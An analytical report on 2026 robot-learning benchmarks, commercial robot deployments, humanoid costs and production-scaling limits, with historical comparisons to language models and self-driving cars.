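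Two tests that autumn suggested that language models and specialised policies have different strengths. RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark, compared four language models with the specialised policy Paimon. The language models were better than specialised policies at following instructions and judging space, but all four trailed Paimon at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves, as 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports. In one case a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly until prompted to hold the handles. Combining GPT-6 Astra with π0.5 produced 48% success on part of RoboDojo, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026).

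The most direct evidence of progress comes from Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks on real two-armed robots run by XDOF, a robot infrastructure company. Each task gets 30 attempts, and people label the grasping errors and collisions. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that average success rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. With 480 attempts, the standard error is about two points, so chance can't explain the gain. The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

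Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of nine models on a simulated Unitree G1. Each model practised a task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then made ten attempts in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including all ten at each of playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. Ten successes in ten attempts are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26% on each of those tasks. Together, the nine models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry in the washing machine.

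GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, a test with ten workplace scenes and jobs such as making milk tea and coffee, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

| Test, 2026 | Setting | Best result for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | simulated arm, kitchen tasks, direct control | 5.5% |
| Ember-0, September | real arms, 16 tasks | 19.6% |
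| Ember-0, November | real arms, 16 tasks | 41.2% |
| Artificial Analysis, November | simulated humanoid, 10 tasks | 61% |
| RoboDojo's hardest real tasks, November | real robots | about 10% |
| Robots' Last Exam, November | workplace scenes | 0 for manipulation |

Only the two Ember-0 rows are directly comparable. The others differ in tasks, robots and the tools available to the model, and Berman and colleagues found that the method of control affected scores as much as the choice of model did.

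The result on RoboDojo's hardest real tasks comes from Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Playground, which evaluates robot models for developers, combines many benchmarks into one rating, like those used in chess. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of outscoring a rival. The top model's odds against π0, a robot model from 2024, doubled about every five months for two years, and since September they have doubled about every five weeks.

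That faster rate depends heavily on two releases. The newest Claude and GPT models, released within eight days of each other, raised the top rating by 281 points. This multiplied the odds by about five, which on a logarithmic scale is more than half of the roughly ninefold gain over three months. Specialised robot models stayed on the slower trend. The rating measures how often one model outscores another, so a model can have odds of 100 to 1 against π0 and still fail most of the hardest tasks.

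Counting failed attempts, the top language model on RoboDojo's real robots took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing per completed task. It failed nine times out of ten, so each attempt took about three minutes and cost about $11.50. A person paid $20 an hour earns $1 in three minutes. Even if it never failed, the model would have to become much cheaper to compete with a person working at the same speed.

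These results weaken the assumption that capability depends mainly on hours of robot data. The two leading models on Playground's index are general-purpose systems that control robots by writing code. But their robot skill is higher than expected from their coding scores, and Playground suspects that their developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, trained them specifically for robots. If so, the training may have included robot data, but neither company has published how much, if any, it used.

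### Robots in paid work

Benchmarks measure a model's skill on a fixed list of tasks, usually over a few dozen attempts. Company records cover far more repetitions, but only on jobs the company chose, and they rarely include failures.

The clearest cases of production work are in warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that picks items, from books to bags of sweets, out of storage pods and stows others in them. It handles each item at nearly human speed, in an area without people, and calls for help when it can't handle something. Amazon's engineers reported in 2025 that the stowing version had placed more than 500,000 items in one warehouse. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers for customers such as Gap, apparently faster than people do, though an employee has to move it into position. Rivière and Denain consider Stretch the stronger commercial case because Amazon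 had officially described Vulcan as a beta a year earlier.

Both robots do one kind of job in a space that suits them, and neither is a humanoid. They show that autonomous handling can pay, but they are weak evidence that scaling up general-purpose training led to paid work.

DYNA Robotics is closer to what the scaling argument predicts, because its robot uses a pretrained model, DYNA-1. In a 24-hour test, the robot folded more than 850 napkins without human intervention, with a 99.4% success rate, or about five failures. DYNA puts its speed at about 60% of a person's. But each napkin took about 100 seconds, so either the fold was elaborate or DYNA's comparison overstates the robot's speed.

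DYNA's robots then folded over 200,000 towels in three months at Monster Laundry for ten commercial clients, who accepted 99% of them. At the napkin speed, one robot would need about 5,700 hours to fold that many, far more than it could work in three months, so DYNA either used several robots or folded towels faster. This is real work at a useful scale, but towels and napkins are uniform. Rivière and Denain still rate laundry as validated only in the lab, because nobody has deployed a robot that handles the full range of ordinary clothes.

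CATL, the Chinese battery maker, uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and says they work at human speed with 99% reliability. The connectors hang on flexible cables, which makes this one of the harder jobs robots do in factories. At 99% reliability, if a pack had 20 connectors and the robot got only one try at each, 18% of packs would need correction. The figures are CATL's own, and it hasn't said how many packs the robots have worked on or how often staff step in.

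Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract, according to the *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* by New Market Pitch, a firm that sells market research. Agility announced the contract in June 2024 and the 100,000th tote in November 2025, so the average was under 300 totes per working day. A person moving one tote a minute could move that many in less than five hours. The average may be low because the site had no more totes for Digit to move, and the total doesn't show how many robots shared the work.

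Figure's robots at a BMW plant in South Carolina are probably the best-known humanoids in a factory. In November 2025 Figure reported that over 11 months they had run for about 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for more than 30,000 cars, or about 72 parts an hour. Figure then retired this generation of robot. The robots did real factory work, but 1,250 hours over 11 months looks more like a long pilot than routine production.

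Loki Robotics is more open about human help. The company says its wheeled cleaning robots have run eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but that a person had to steer them remotely in many unusual cases. The robots take about ten times as long as a person to take out the trash.

| Robot | Work | Published record | Source of the figures | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
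| Vulcan | picking and stowing items | over 500,000 items stowed | Amazon | production in Amazon's own warehouses |
| Stretch | unloading boxes | over 99% reliable | roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain | production for paying customers |
| DYNA's folding robots | towels and napkins | over 200,000 towels in three months, 99% accepted | DYNA | paid work |
| CATL's humanoids | battery connectors | 99% reliable | CATL | production in CATL's own plant, scale unknown |
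| Digit | moving totes | over 100,000 totes | Agility, via New Market Pitch | paid contract |
| Figure's humanoids | loading car parts | over 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours | Figure | pilot |
| Loki's cleaning robots | cleaning offices and campuses | eight-hour shifts for over six months | Loki | early deployment with remote help |

The table leaves out robots bought for research, display or data collection, which made up most of the humanoid purchases that 刘 described.

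None of these seven records gives output, hours and human interventions together, so an outsider can't work out what any of the robots costs per completed task. DYNA's napkin test includes all three, but it lasted one day. A useful record would also count the jobs staff took away from the robot because it couldn't do them. A robot that handles 99% of the parcels it receives may look reliable only because staff have already removed the floppy bags.

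## What robots cost and how fast they can be made

Data, compute and algorithms produce a policy, which needs a robot body to do physical work. A developer can copy a policy to 10,000 robots in a day at almost no cost, but a factory has to build each robot and somebody has to repair it. If robots stay expensive or scarce, they could become far more capable without many more of them doing paid work.

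### Prices and production costs

Humanoids on sale in 2026 cost from about $5,000 to about $90,000. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) gives Unitree's list prices and the half-year results of UBTech, which makes humanoids for factories. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) gives AgiBot's revenue and shipments. For companies that don't publish prices, dividing revenue by robots shipped gives a rough estimate, but it is too high because revenue also includes services and other products.

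| Robot | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1 Air | $4,900 | list price before tax and shipping |
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 | list price before tax and shipping |
| Unitree H2 | $29,900 | list price before tax and shipping |
| All Unitree humanoids, 2025 | about $24,000 | average sale price |
| AgiBot humanoids, first half of 2026 | at most about $29,000 | revenue divided by robots |
| XPeng IRON | above $43,000 | planned price for 2027 |
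| UBTech full-size humanoids, first half of 2026 | at most about $92,000 | revenue divided by robots |

Unitree's 2026 stock-market filing makes it possible to estimate what a humanoid costs to make. The average one sold for 167,600 yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) gives a gross margin of 62.9% on humanoids for the same period. Gross margin is the share of the price left after the direct cost of making the product, so the cost was

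167,600 × (1 − 0.629) ≈ 62,000 yuan

or about $8,900. That covers parts and assembly but not research, and it doesn't show how much of the money went on motors, gears or hands. It is plausible, because Global Times' *Shanghai Stock Exchange to review Unitree Robotics IPO on June 1* (2026) puts the margin on all of Unitree's core businesses at 60.13% for 2025.

A humanoid built for factories costs much more. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports a gross margin of 28.65% for UBTech. If that margin applied to the company's full-size humanoids, each would cost about $65,000 to make and support. This estimate is rough because the margin covers everything UBTech sells.

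Most of Unitree's humanoids go to universities and research institutes, and its best-selling G1 is a small robot. A body that could take over a warehouse job would probably cost more than $8,900 to make, but nobody knows how much more.

### The experience curve

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, a 2025 essay, estimated how far costs might fall with mass production. Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He used an experience curve, in which each doubling of production cuts the unit cost by a fixed percentage r:

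cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − r)^n

One estimate starts from a humanoid costing $100,000 and world output of about 10,000 a year. It assumes that the cost falls 20% with each doubling, because solar energy became about 20% cheaper with each doubling and estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. Ten doublings raise output about a thousandfold, to 10 million robots a year, and bring the cost to 100,000 × 0.8^10, or about $10,700, which is roughly what it costs to make a car.

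| Cost reduction per doubling | Cost after ten doublings | Yearly output needed to reach $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $34,900 | 38 billion |
| 20% | $10,700 | 13 million |
| 30% | $2,800 | 880,000 |

If the cost of a robot fell 10% with each doubling of production, robots would never get as cheap as Todd expects, because the world would have to build several per person every year. If it fell 30%, a few large factories could make enough robots to bring the cost down that far.

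The starting cost matters almost as much. Unitree's cost of $8,900 per robot is already below Todd's final figure, though the company makes only about 5,000 robots a year. Ten doublings of production, each cutting cost by 20%, would bring it down to about $950, while a $92,000 UBTech robot would fall to about $9,900.

Average prices can also fall because makers sell simpler robots, even if experience hasn't made production cheaper. Unitree's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 1.15 billion yuan, and Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, estimates that it shipped more than 7,000 humanoids. If humanoids brought in about half the revenue, as in 2025, their average price was about 85,000 yuan, roughly half the 2025 average. Total production had little more than doubled by then. That is a faster drop per doubling than in any industry in Todd's range, so much of it probably came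 from a shift to cheaper models.

Todd thinks costs could fall another tenfold, since a humanoid contains about a tenth of the material in a car. He then doubles the result to $2,000 to allow for the parts that control fine movement. A commenter on the essay objected that weight is a poor guide to cost, because a car is mechanically simple and a humanoid is full of small, precise joints. The commenter also expected humanoids to remain hand-built for 20 years. Unitree's sales of 5,215 humanoids in 2025 count against that prediction, but the objection about weight is reasonable, especially for hands.

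The closest precedent is the robot dog, although it doesn't need hands. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, April 2026) reports that Chinese makers led by Unitree have cut prices by more than 90% compared with Boston Dynamics, and that the cheapest four-legged robots cost about $1,600.

### Repairs and hands

A cheap robot can be expensive to run if it wears out quickly. Todd assumes that a humanoid works around the clock for three years and that repairs cost a third of its purchase price each year. He started from the 10% a year that car owners might spend and raised it because robots are more complex.

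In an exchange with readers, Todd argued that repairs wouldn't change his cost estimate much, because he had assumed a life of only three years and expected repair shops to become as common as those for cars. One reader replied that this underestimates wear, though neither of them had data on humanoids. An average American car covers about 15,000 miles a year, but a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about 22 times as many. If repairs rise in proportion, they would cost 220% of the purchase price each year instead of 10%. For a $10,700 robot, that is about $23,500 a year, compared with the $3,600 a year implied by Todd's three-year life.

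Hands are likely to wear out first because they have many small moving parts and touch everything the robot handles. Figure's robots averaged 72 parts an hour in the BMW plant. At that rate, a robot working 20 hours a day would close its hand about 525,000 times a year. A hand that lasts a million grasps would need replacing after almost two years, and one that lasts 100,000 would need replacing after about ten weeks. Assuming a pair of the less durable hands costs $5,000, replacing them would add about $3.60 to the cost of each working hour. Simple two-fingered grippers have fewer parts to break, which is another reason Physical Intelligence's success with them matters.

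Rental prices would be a better guide to durability than list prices, because the owner pays for repairs out of the rent. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* describes renting as an important business model in China, promoted mainly by companies such as Unitree and AgiBot, and forecasts that companies will set up platforms to maintain the leased robots. Customers elsewhere may find repairs harder because China will require export licences for robot joints, as well as for large legged robots, from 29 December 2026.

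### Epoch AI's production study

Denain and Rivière asked how quickly factories could increase production if robots suddenly became useful. They estimate that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. Production of robot arms is about 570,000 a year and doubles only every eight years. They distrust the humanoid trend because the numbers are small and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

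The table shows how fast production of complex goods grew after sudden surges in demand. A growth factor of 1.25 means that output rose 25% a year.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
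| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

One estimate is based on a hypothetical surge in humanoid production at the end of 2027. It assumes that output will have reached 200,000 a year by then, with growth slowed to doubling every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year. The surge would multiply that growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2, the range for the cases considered most comparable, so output would grow 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year. After three years, it would reach 9 to 34 million a year, rounded in the estimate to 10 to 30 million.

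This range depends heavily on which cases are used. With the drones' speed-up of 1.2, the same calculation gives about 5 million a year, and with synthetic rubber's 4.65 it gives over 300 million. War is also an odd comparison, since governments in wartime can order car makers to build tanks. But robots that could do most manual work might attract more money than any wartime programme.

Denain and Rivière think that, given unlimited money, a new robot factory would take six to nine months in China, but usually two years or more elsewhere. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Converting an existing car plant in the United States takes six to ten months. Trade barriers could push production towards countries where factories take longer to build. Unitree's current robots have US approval, but future models could be barred from sale there, according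 to DealStreetAsia's *Humanoid robot maker Unitree targets $9b valuation in Shanghai IPO*.

Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or roughly 20 very large Tesla plants. They scale up from RoboFab, Agility Robotics' 70,000-square-foot factory, assuming it can make 6,000 robots a year. Its target is 10,000, but it currently makes 150 to 500, so nobody has yet demonstrated the output per square foot that the estimate assumes. Their estimate of 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers also looks low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at that density the factories would need about 800,000. Denain and Rivière expect large plants to need fewer workers per robot, but the plants would have to be nearly seven times as efficient to need only 120,000.

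Parts are the tighter limit. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are plentiful, but precision reducers are not. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast with little force, and the reducer lowers the speed and increases the force so that a small motor can lift a leg. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list has six planetary reducers in joints such as the thighs, four cycloidal reducers in joints such as the elbows, and about 12 strain wave gears where space is tight.

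| Type | World output a year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | about 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | about 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | about 12 million | about 12 | 1 million |

The scarcest part limits production, as in the bottleneck model. Here that part is the reducer, and current supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year only if no reducers go to other machines. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's force and position, would run short next, at about 1.25 million robots a year.

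Better hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think designs like this could triple the number of reducers per robot. If all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, today's supply would cover only about 210,000 robots a year. Fingers also need much smaller gears than other joints, and existing suppliers may not be equipped to make them in bulk. So even if developers solve the problem of touch, Brooks may be right that hands matter.

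Reducers are easier to make than chips because they need no clean room, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans. A surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold. Considering both parts supply and factory capacity, they think makers could clearly reach a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They call 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer output grows quickly and new factories open on time. More than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands.

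All these figures depend on the study's starting assumption that robots have become able to do most of the manual work people do. The claim about data, compute and algorithms is supposed to predict that leap in capability, so the study is no evidence that it will happen. The study does help estimate the delay that building robot bodies would add afterwards, which is several years between a capable robot and millions of them at work.

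Funding is also limited. Modern Robotics & A.I., citing Caixin, reports that investment in Chinese humanoid companies fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June 2026 to 8.7 billion in October.

### Shipments and buyers in 2026

Counterpoint's estimates suggest that production is close to the path Denain and Rivière assumed. More than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports Counterpoint's third-quarter figure of over 16,000, which brings the total for the first three quarters above 38,000. Third-quarter shipments are equivalent to about 64,000 robots a year. Reaching 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 would require that rate to double about every nine months, as Denain and Rivière assumed.

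That rate is also only about an eighth of the reducer limit. In 2026, a shortage of customers with work the robots can do limits humanoid production, though the supply of parts may limit it one day.

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. TechNode (2026) gives a world total of about 19,100, while TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) cites figures from the research firm IDC that imply about 24,000. Counts for Chinese makers alone are higher. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites a Chinese industry alliance that counts over 30,000, and 刘 puts the number above 40,000. Much of the difference probably comes from what each group counts as a humanoid and how far it trusts company figures. In every count, shipments have grown several-fold since the first half of 2025.

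UBTech accounted for more than half of the third-quarter increase, going from about 500 robots a quarter to about 3,200. Infox.ru links this rise to a new series of lifelike robots for dealing with visitors. AgiBot's 28.8% share works out at about 4,600 robots, slightly below its quarterly average in the first half of the year.

How the robots are used matters more than how many are sold. In the first half of the year, over 60% of humanoids went to entertainment, performance, research and data collection, and another 19% greeted or guided people. Factories took 13% and warehouses 5%, or about 4,000 robots together. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses make up more than 70%, but "commercial" may include paid performances and reception work. IDC (2026) found that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

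Some of this demand comes from the hope of a scale-up. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* reports that robots bought to produce training data made up 22% of humanoid sales revenue in 2025, and those bought for manufacturing made up 17%. If data collection moves from teleoperated robots to cameras worn by people, sales of robots for data production could shrink even while training grows.

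Shops, theme parks and public transport accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. A robot that greets theme park visitors does paid work but may hardly need to handle objects, so its sales are little evidence of whether robots can do a warehouse job. Ethan Qi of Counterpoint told Infox.ru that industrial use is still mostly experimental. Counterpoint expects it to expand more noticeably in the first half of 2027.

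### Expansion with and without superintelligence

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, without robots that build robots or AI that directs the whole process. Todd also began with a human-run expansion, but a faster one. World car production comes to about 135 billion kilograms a year. If factories could switch half of that capacity to 80-kilogram robots, they would make about 840 million robots a year, perhaps within five years.

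Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied that the estimate for a human-run scale-up seemed about right. He recalled that production of combat aircraft in the Second World War rose about tenfold in one or two years before slowing, and guessed that humanoid production could grow from 10,000 a year to a billion a year in five years. If superintelligent AI directed every step and governments waived the rules, he expected production to reach a billion a year within about a year of the AI's arrival, with most of those robots far better than today's. He found a faster scale-up easier to imagine than a slower one, though he acknowledged that he might be biased.

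Todd thought even the first of these was a lot to ask, since it means tenfold growth every year for five years. The fastest case in Epoch AI's table grew 4.65-fold a year, and at that rate going from 10,000 to a billion would take seven and a half years. He agreed that superintelligence could plausibly make things about five times faster.

Kokotajlo's faster case would take much more than good planning. Starting from the third-quarter rate, output would have to double every 26 days to reach a billion robots a year in twelve months, while the fastest new factories take six months to build. A billion robots built from Denain and Rivière's parts list would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current world output. Batteries are less of a problem. If each robot carried enough for eight hours at the 0.3 kilowatts that Todd gives for Optimus, a billion robots would need slightly more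 than the 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries the world now makes each year.

A superintelligent planner might avoid these limits by designing robots with fewer precision gears, or by having robots make parts for other robots. Another commenter pointed out that individuals can already build impressive mechanical hands, which suggests that dexterous robot hands could make more hands without new heavy machinery. This is a reasonable argument for growth faster than in wartime, but the step from there to a billion robots in a year is a guess, and Kokotajlo presents it as one. Denain and Rivière's ranges are the better guide if people still run the factories in 2030, but could be far too low otherwise.

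### The cost of an hour of robot work

Todd expects a humanoid to eventually cost less than $1 an hour, and perhaps less than 20 cents. The purchase price of a $10,000 robot that works nonstop for three years comes to about 40 cents an hour. Repairs double that, and electricity adds 3 cents. He allows up to $10 an hour for running the AI at first, but expects that to fall threefold every year and become negligible within six years.

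The estimate is for a robot as fast as a person that needs no help. For a slower robot that needs some, rearranging the earlier break-even condition gives the cost of one human hour's worth of work:

(k + s × w) / r

where k is the hourly cost of the machine, s is the share of its working time for which a person has to help, and w and r are the hourly wage and the robot's relative speed, as before. A $10,700 robot that works 20 hours a day for three years runs for 21,900 hours. That makes 49 cents an hour to buy, 49 for repairs and 3 for electricity, so k is about $1.01. If a person on $20 an hour helps for two of the 20 hours, that adds $2. At a quarter of human speed, the total of $3.01 becomes about $12.

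The table repeats the calculation for the prices on Todd's experience curve. It leaves out the cost of running the AI.

| Price of robot | Human speed, no help | Quarter speed, no help | Quarter speed, 2 hours' help in 20 | Quarter speed, 4 hours' help in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $9.16 | $37 | $45 | $53 |
| $34,900 | $3.22 | $13 | $21 | $29 |
| $10,700 | $1.01 | $4 | $12 | $20 |
| $2,800 | $0.29 | $1 | $9 | $17 |

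Making robot bodies cheaper saves less and less as their price falls. With two hours of help at a quarter of human speed, the helper's wages come to $8 for the work a person does in an hour, so even a free robot could not cost less than that. At a tenth of human speed, the wages would come to $20, and the robot would save nothing. Once a robot costs about $10,000, making it faster or more independent saves far more than making it cheaper, and its speed and independence depend mainly on the policy.

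Repairs could cancel much of the saving. If the $10,700 robot needed repairs costing 220% of its price each year, as the comparison with a hard-driven car suggests, the $12 would rise to $23.

At today's prices, a robot that cost as much as Unitree's H2, worked at a quarter of human speed and needed two hours of help a day would do an hour's worth of human work for about $19, just under the $20 wage. A UBTech robot would cost about $42 under the same conditions. Unitree could cut its prices by more than half and still cover its production costs, so the $19 figure could fall. Both figures apply only to jobs the robots can already do.

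The AI can cost more than everything else combined. A small policy that runs on the robot's own chip adds little to the cost, but the language model that led RoboDojo's hardest real tasks in November 2026 cost about $230 per hour to run. If that fell threefold every year, as Todd assumes, it would reach $1 per hour in about five years.

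## Earlier technologies and current forecasts

The cost of robot work depends mostly on how fast and independent robots become, and no cost formula can predict when that will happen. Two ways to estimate the timing are to look at past technologies and at the forecasts of people who follow the field.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

All three inputs for language models arguably existed by June 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer. The web already held more text than anyone was training on, and developers could rent chips by the hour. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and took about 160 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. InstructGPT came in early 2022 and ChatGPT that November. By this count, impressive capability came three years after the inputs were in place, and mass use came after more than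 five.

Larger training runs alone had not produced something ordinary people wanted to use. Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, OpenAI added training on human ratings and a free chat interface. In robotics, practice by trial and error may serve the same purpose, although Levine calls that problem unsolved.

The 2017 date is obvious only in hindsight. On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already published papers on it. Both predictions were correct, and the paper, which introduced the transformer, was then six months old. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says he had no idea that it would be language models. An expert who expected a breakthrough could not tell which ingredients were ready, and anyone who says in 2026 that the inputs for robot learning exist has the same difficulty.

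The starting date is also debatable. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks starts with the first mathematical models of neurons in 1943 and counts about sixty years of research behind language models. Starting in 2012, when deep neural networks overtook older image-recognition methods, gives ten years.

Language models also had advantages that robots lack. People had written GPT-3's 300 billion tokens of training text for other reasons, whereas companies must pay for most robot data. OpenAI could also serve ChatGPT to anyone with a browser, while each new robot has to be built. Software can be copied for free, but Brooks estimates that it usually takes 20 years or more to spread. He gives the example of Unix, which Bell Labs began in 1969 and which reached the market in commercial versions about 15 years later. ChatGPT spread much faster because its users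 already owned the hardware and needed no training.

Language models' mistakes also did little harm. Brooks once asked ChatGPT how to move a compiler to Apple's M1 chip, and its detailed instructions relied on library functions that didn't exist. His tools rejected them, and he lost some time. A robot that makes a similar mistake about how to hold a plate could break it.

Robots now share part of the advantage that language models had, because vision-language-action models (VLAs) are built on models that have already learned from text. But robots still can't be copied as easily as language models, and their mistakes are usually more serious.

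### Self-driving cars

A self-driving car is a robot that has to work among people, so its history is a closer comparison. Brooks first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987. Driverless cars seemed practical to a wider public after 2007, when the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for them in a mock city. In 2012 Brooks rode in a Google car onto a California freeway and safely back. That year is a reasonable date for when the inputs became available, because Google had working prototypes that recorded data as they drove, and neural networks had just become good at recognising images.

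Executives then promised far too much. Brooks tracks 20 predictions about self-driving cars from around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he judges that none were met. His standard is strict, since he doesn't count a car as self-driving if remote staff sometimes help it.

Waymo, the successor to the Google project, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. The service has since grown, according to Waymo's own figures. The table draws on InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026), Waymo's company blog and the forecasting company FutureSearch.

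| Date | Paid rides a week | US cities | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 250,000 | – | InsideEVs |
| February 2026 | over 400,000 | 6 | Hong |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 10 | InsideEVs |
| September 2026 | – | 14 | Waymo |
| October 2026 | – | 15 | Hong |
| November 2026 | over 500,000 | – | FutureSearch |

Data from California's regulator provide a check on these claims. Hubbard (2026) uses them in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* to calculate that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier.

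Rare failures explain much of the wait between 2012 and 2026. The journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls that ten years ago Waymo's software handled about 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99% (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). On the curve that fits Xiaomi's robot tests, with an exponent of 0.30, cutting failures a hundredfold in this way would take 100^(1/0.30), or about 4.6 million times as much data. No company could collect that much, so a robot maker in the same position would also need better methods or sensors.

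Showing that failures are rare also takes a large fleet. Waymo estimates that typical drivers would have had 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injuries over the 5.4 million miles its cars drove in Atlanta, or one every 4.5 million miles. Its cars had none, but a fleet only as safe as those drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars are safer would take about three times 4.5 million miles, or 13.5 million, without such a crash. Waymo's cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, so they could do that in under a month. A test fleet driving 100,000 miles a week would need more than two and a half years. Waymo has enough miles across five of its service areas combined to make the comparison, and it reports 94% fewer such crashes than human drivers.

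Some failures appear only at scale. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark light as a stop sign, but sometimes to ask a person for confirmation first. That had worked in smaller outages, but this time the requests piled up and stationary cars blocked junctions. In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways after several safety incidents, and it resumed at the end of July. Hubbard calculates that its California rides in July and August were about 9% below June's level.

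Waymo's cars still need human help. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in California between July and September 2026 in which remote staff assisted a car, or about one every 200 miles. In January, Brooks wrote that people believed the cars needed help every few miles. The regulator's count covers only stops, so it may miss some help that staff give moving cars, but the two figures are very far apart. The rate per mile did not improve from the previous quarter, so help grew in proportion to the miles driven.

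Getting permits and raising money also took time. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Waymo can go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, but moves much more slowly where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. Waymo also has to build its cars. In May 2025 it had 1,500 and announced plans to build 2,000 more with the car-parts maker Magna. It raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed $5 billion in October. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of $372 million. Other businesses account for part of that loss, but Waymo's growth still depends on outside money. Six years after its first public rides without a driver, its flywheel is still running at a loss and so falls short of the break-even condition.

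Robots may be easier or harder to scale up than self-driving cars, depending on the job. A towel-folding robot is unlikely to kill anyone, so its maker doesn't need millions of hours to prove it safe. But a robot hand has to touch objects, which a car is meant to avoid. Brooks also points out that driving needs three controls, for steering, engine and brake, while a humanoid has around 80 joints.

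### How much a few cases can support

Lee also describes visiting a university where Starship's wheeled delivery robots were carrying lunches along the pavements. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company is far bigger, but the robots are not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but suspects a mixture of reliability problems, repair work and thin margins.

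| Technology | Inputs arguably in place | Convincing capability | Wide use | Wait for wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 2017 | 2020 | late 2022 | over 5 years |
| Self-driving cars | 2012 | 2020 | 15 US cities by late 2026 | 14 years and continuing |
| Delivery robots | about 2020 | about 2020 | limited in 2026 | 6 years and continuing |

Walking robots would make a fourth case, since simulation has made them capable while most buyers still want them for research and shows.

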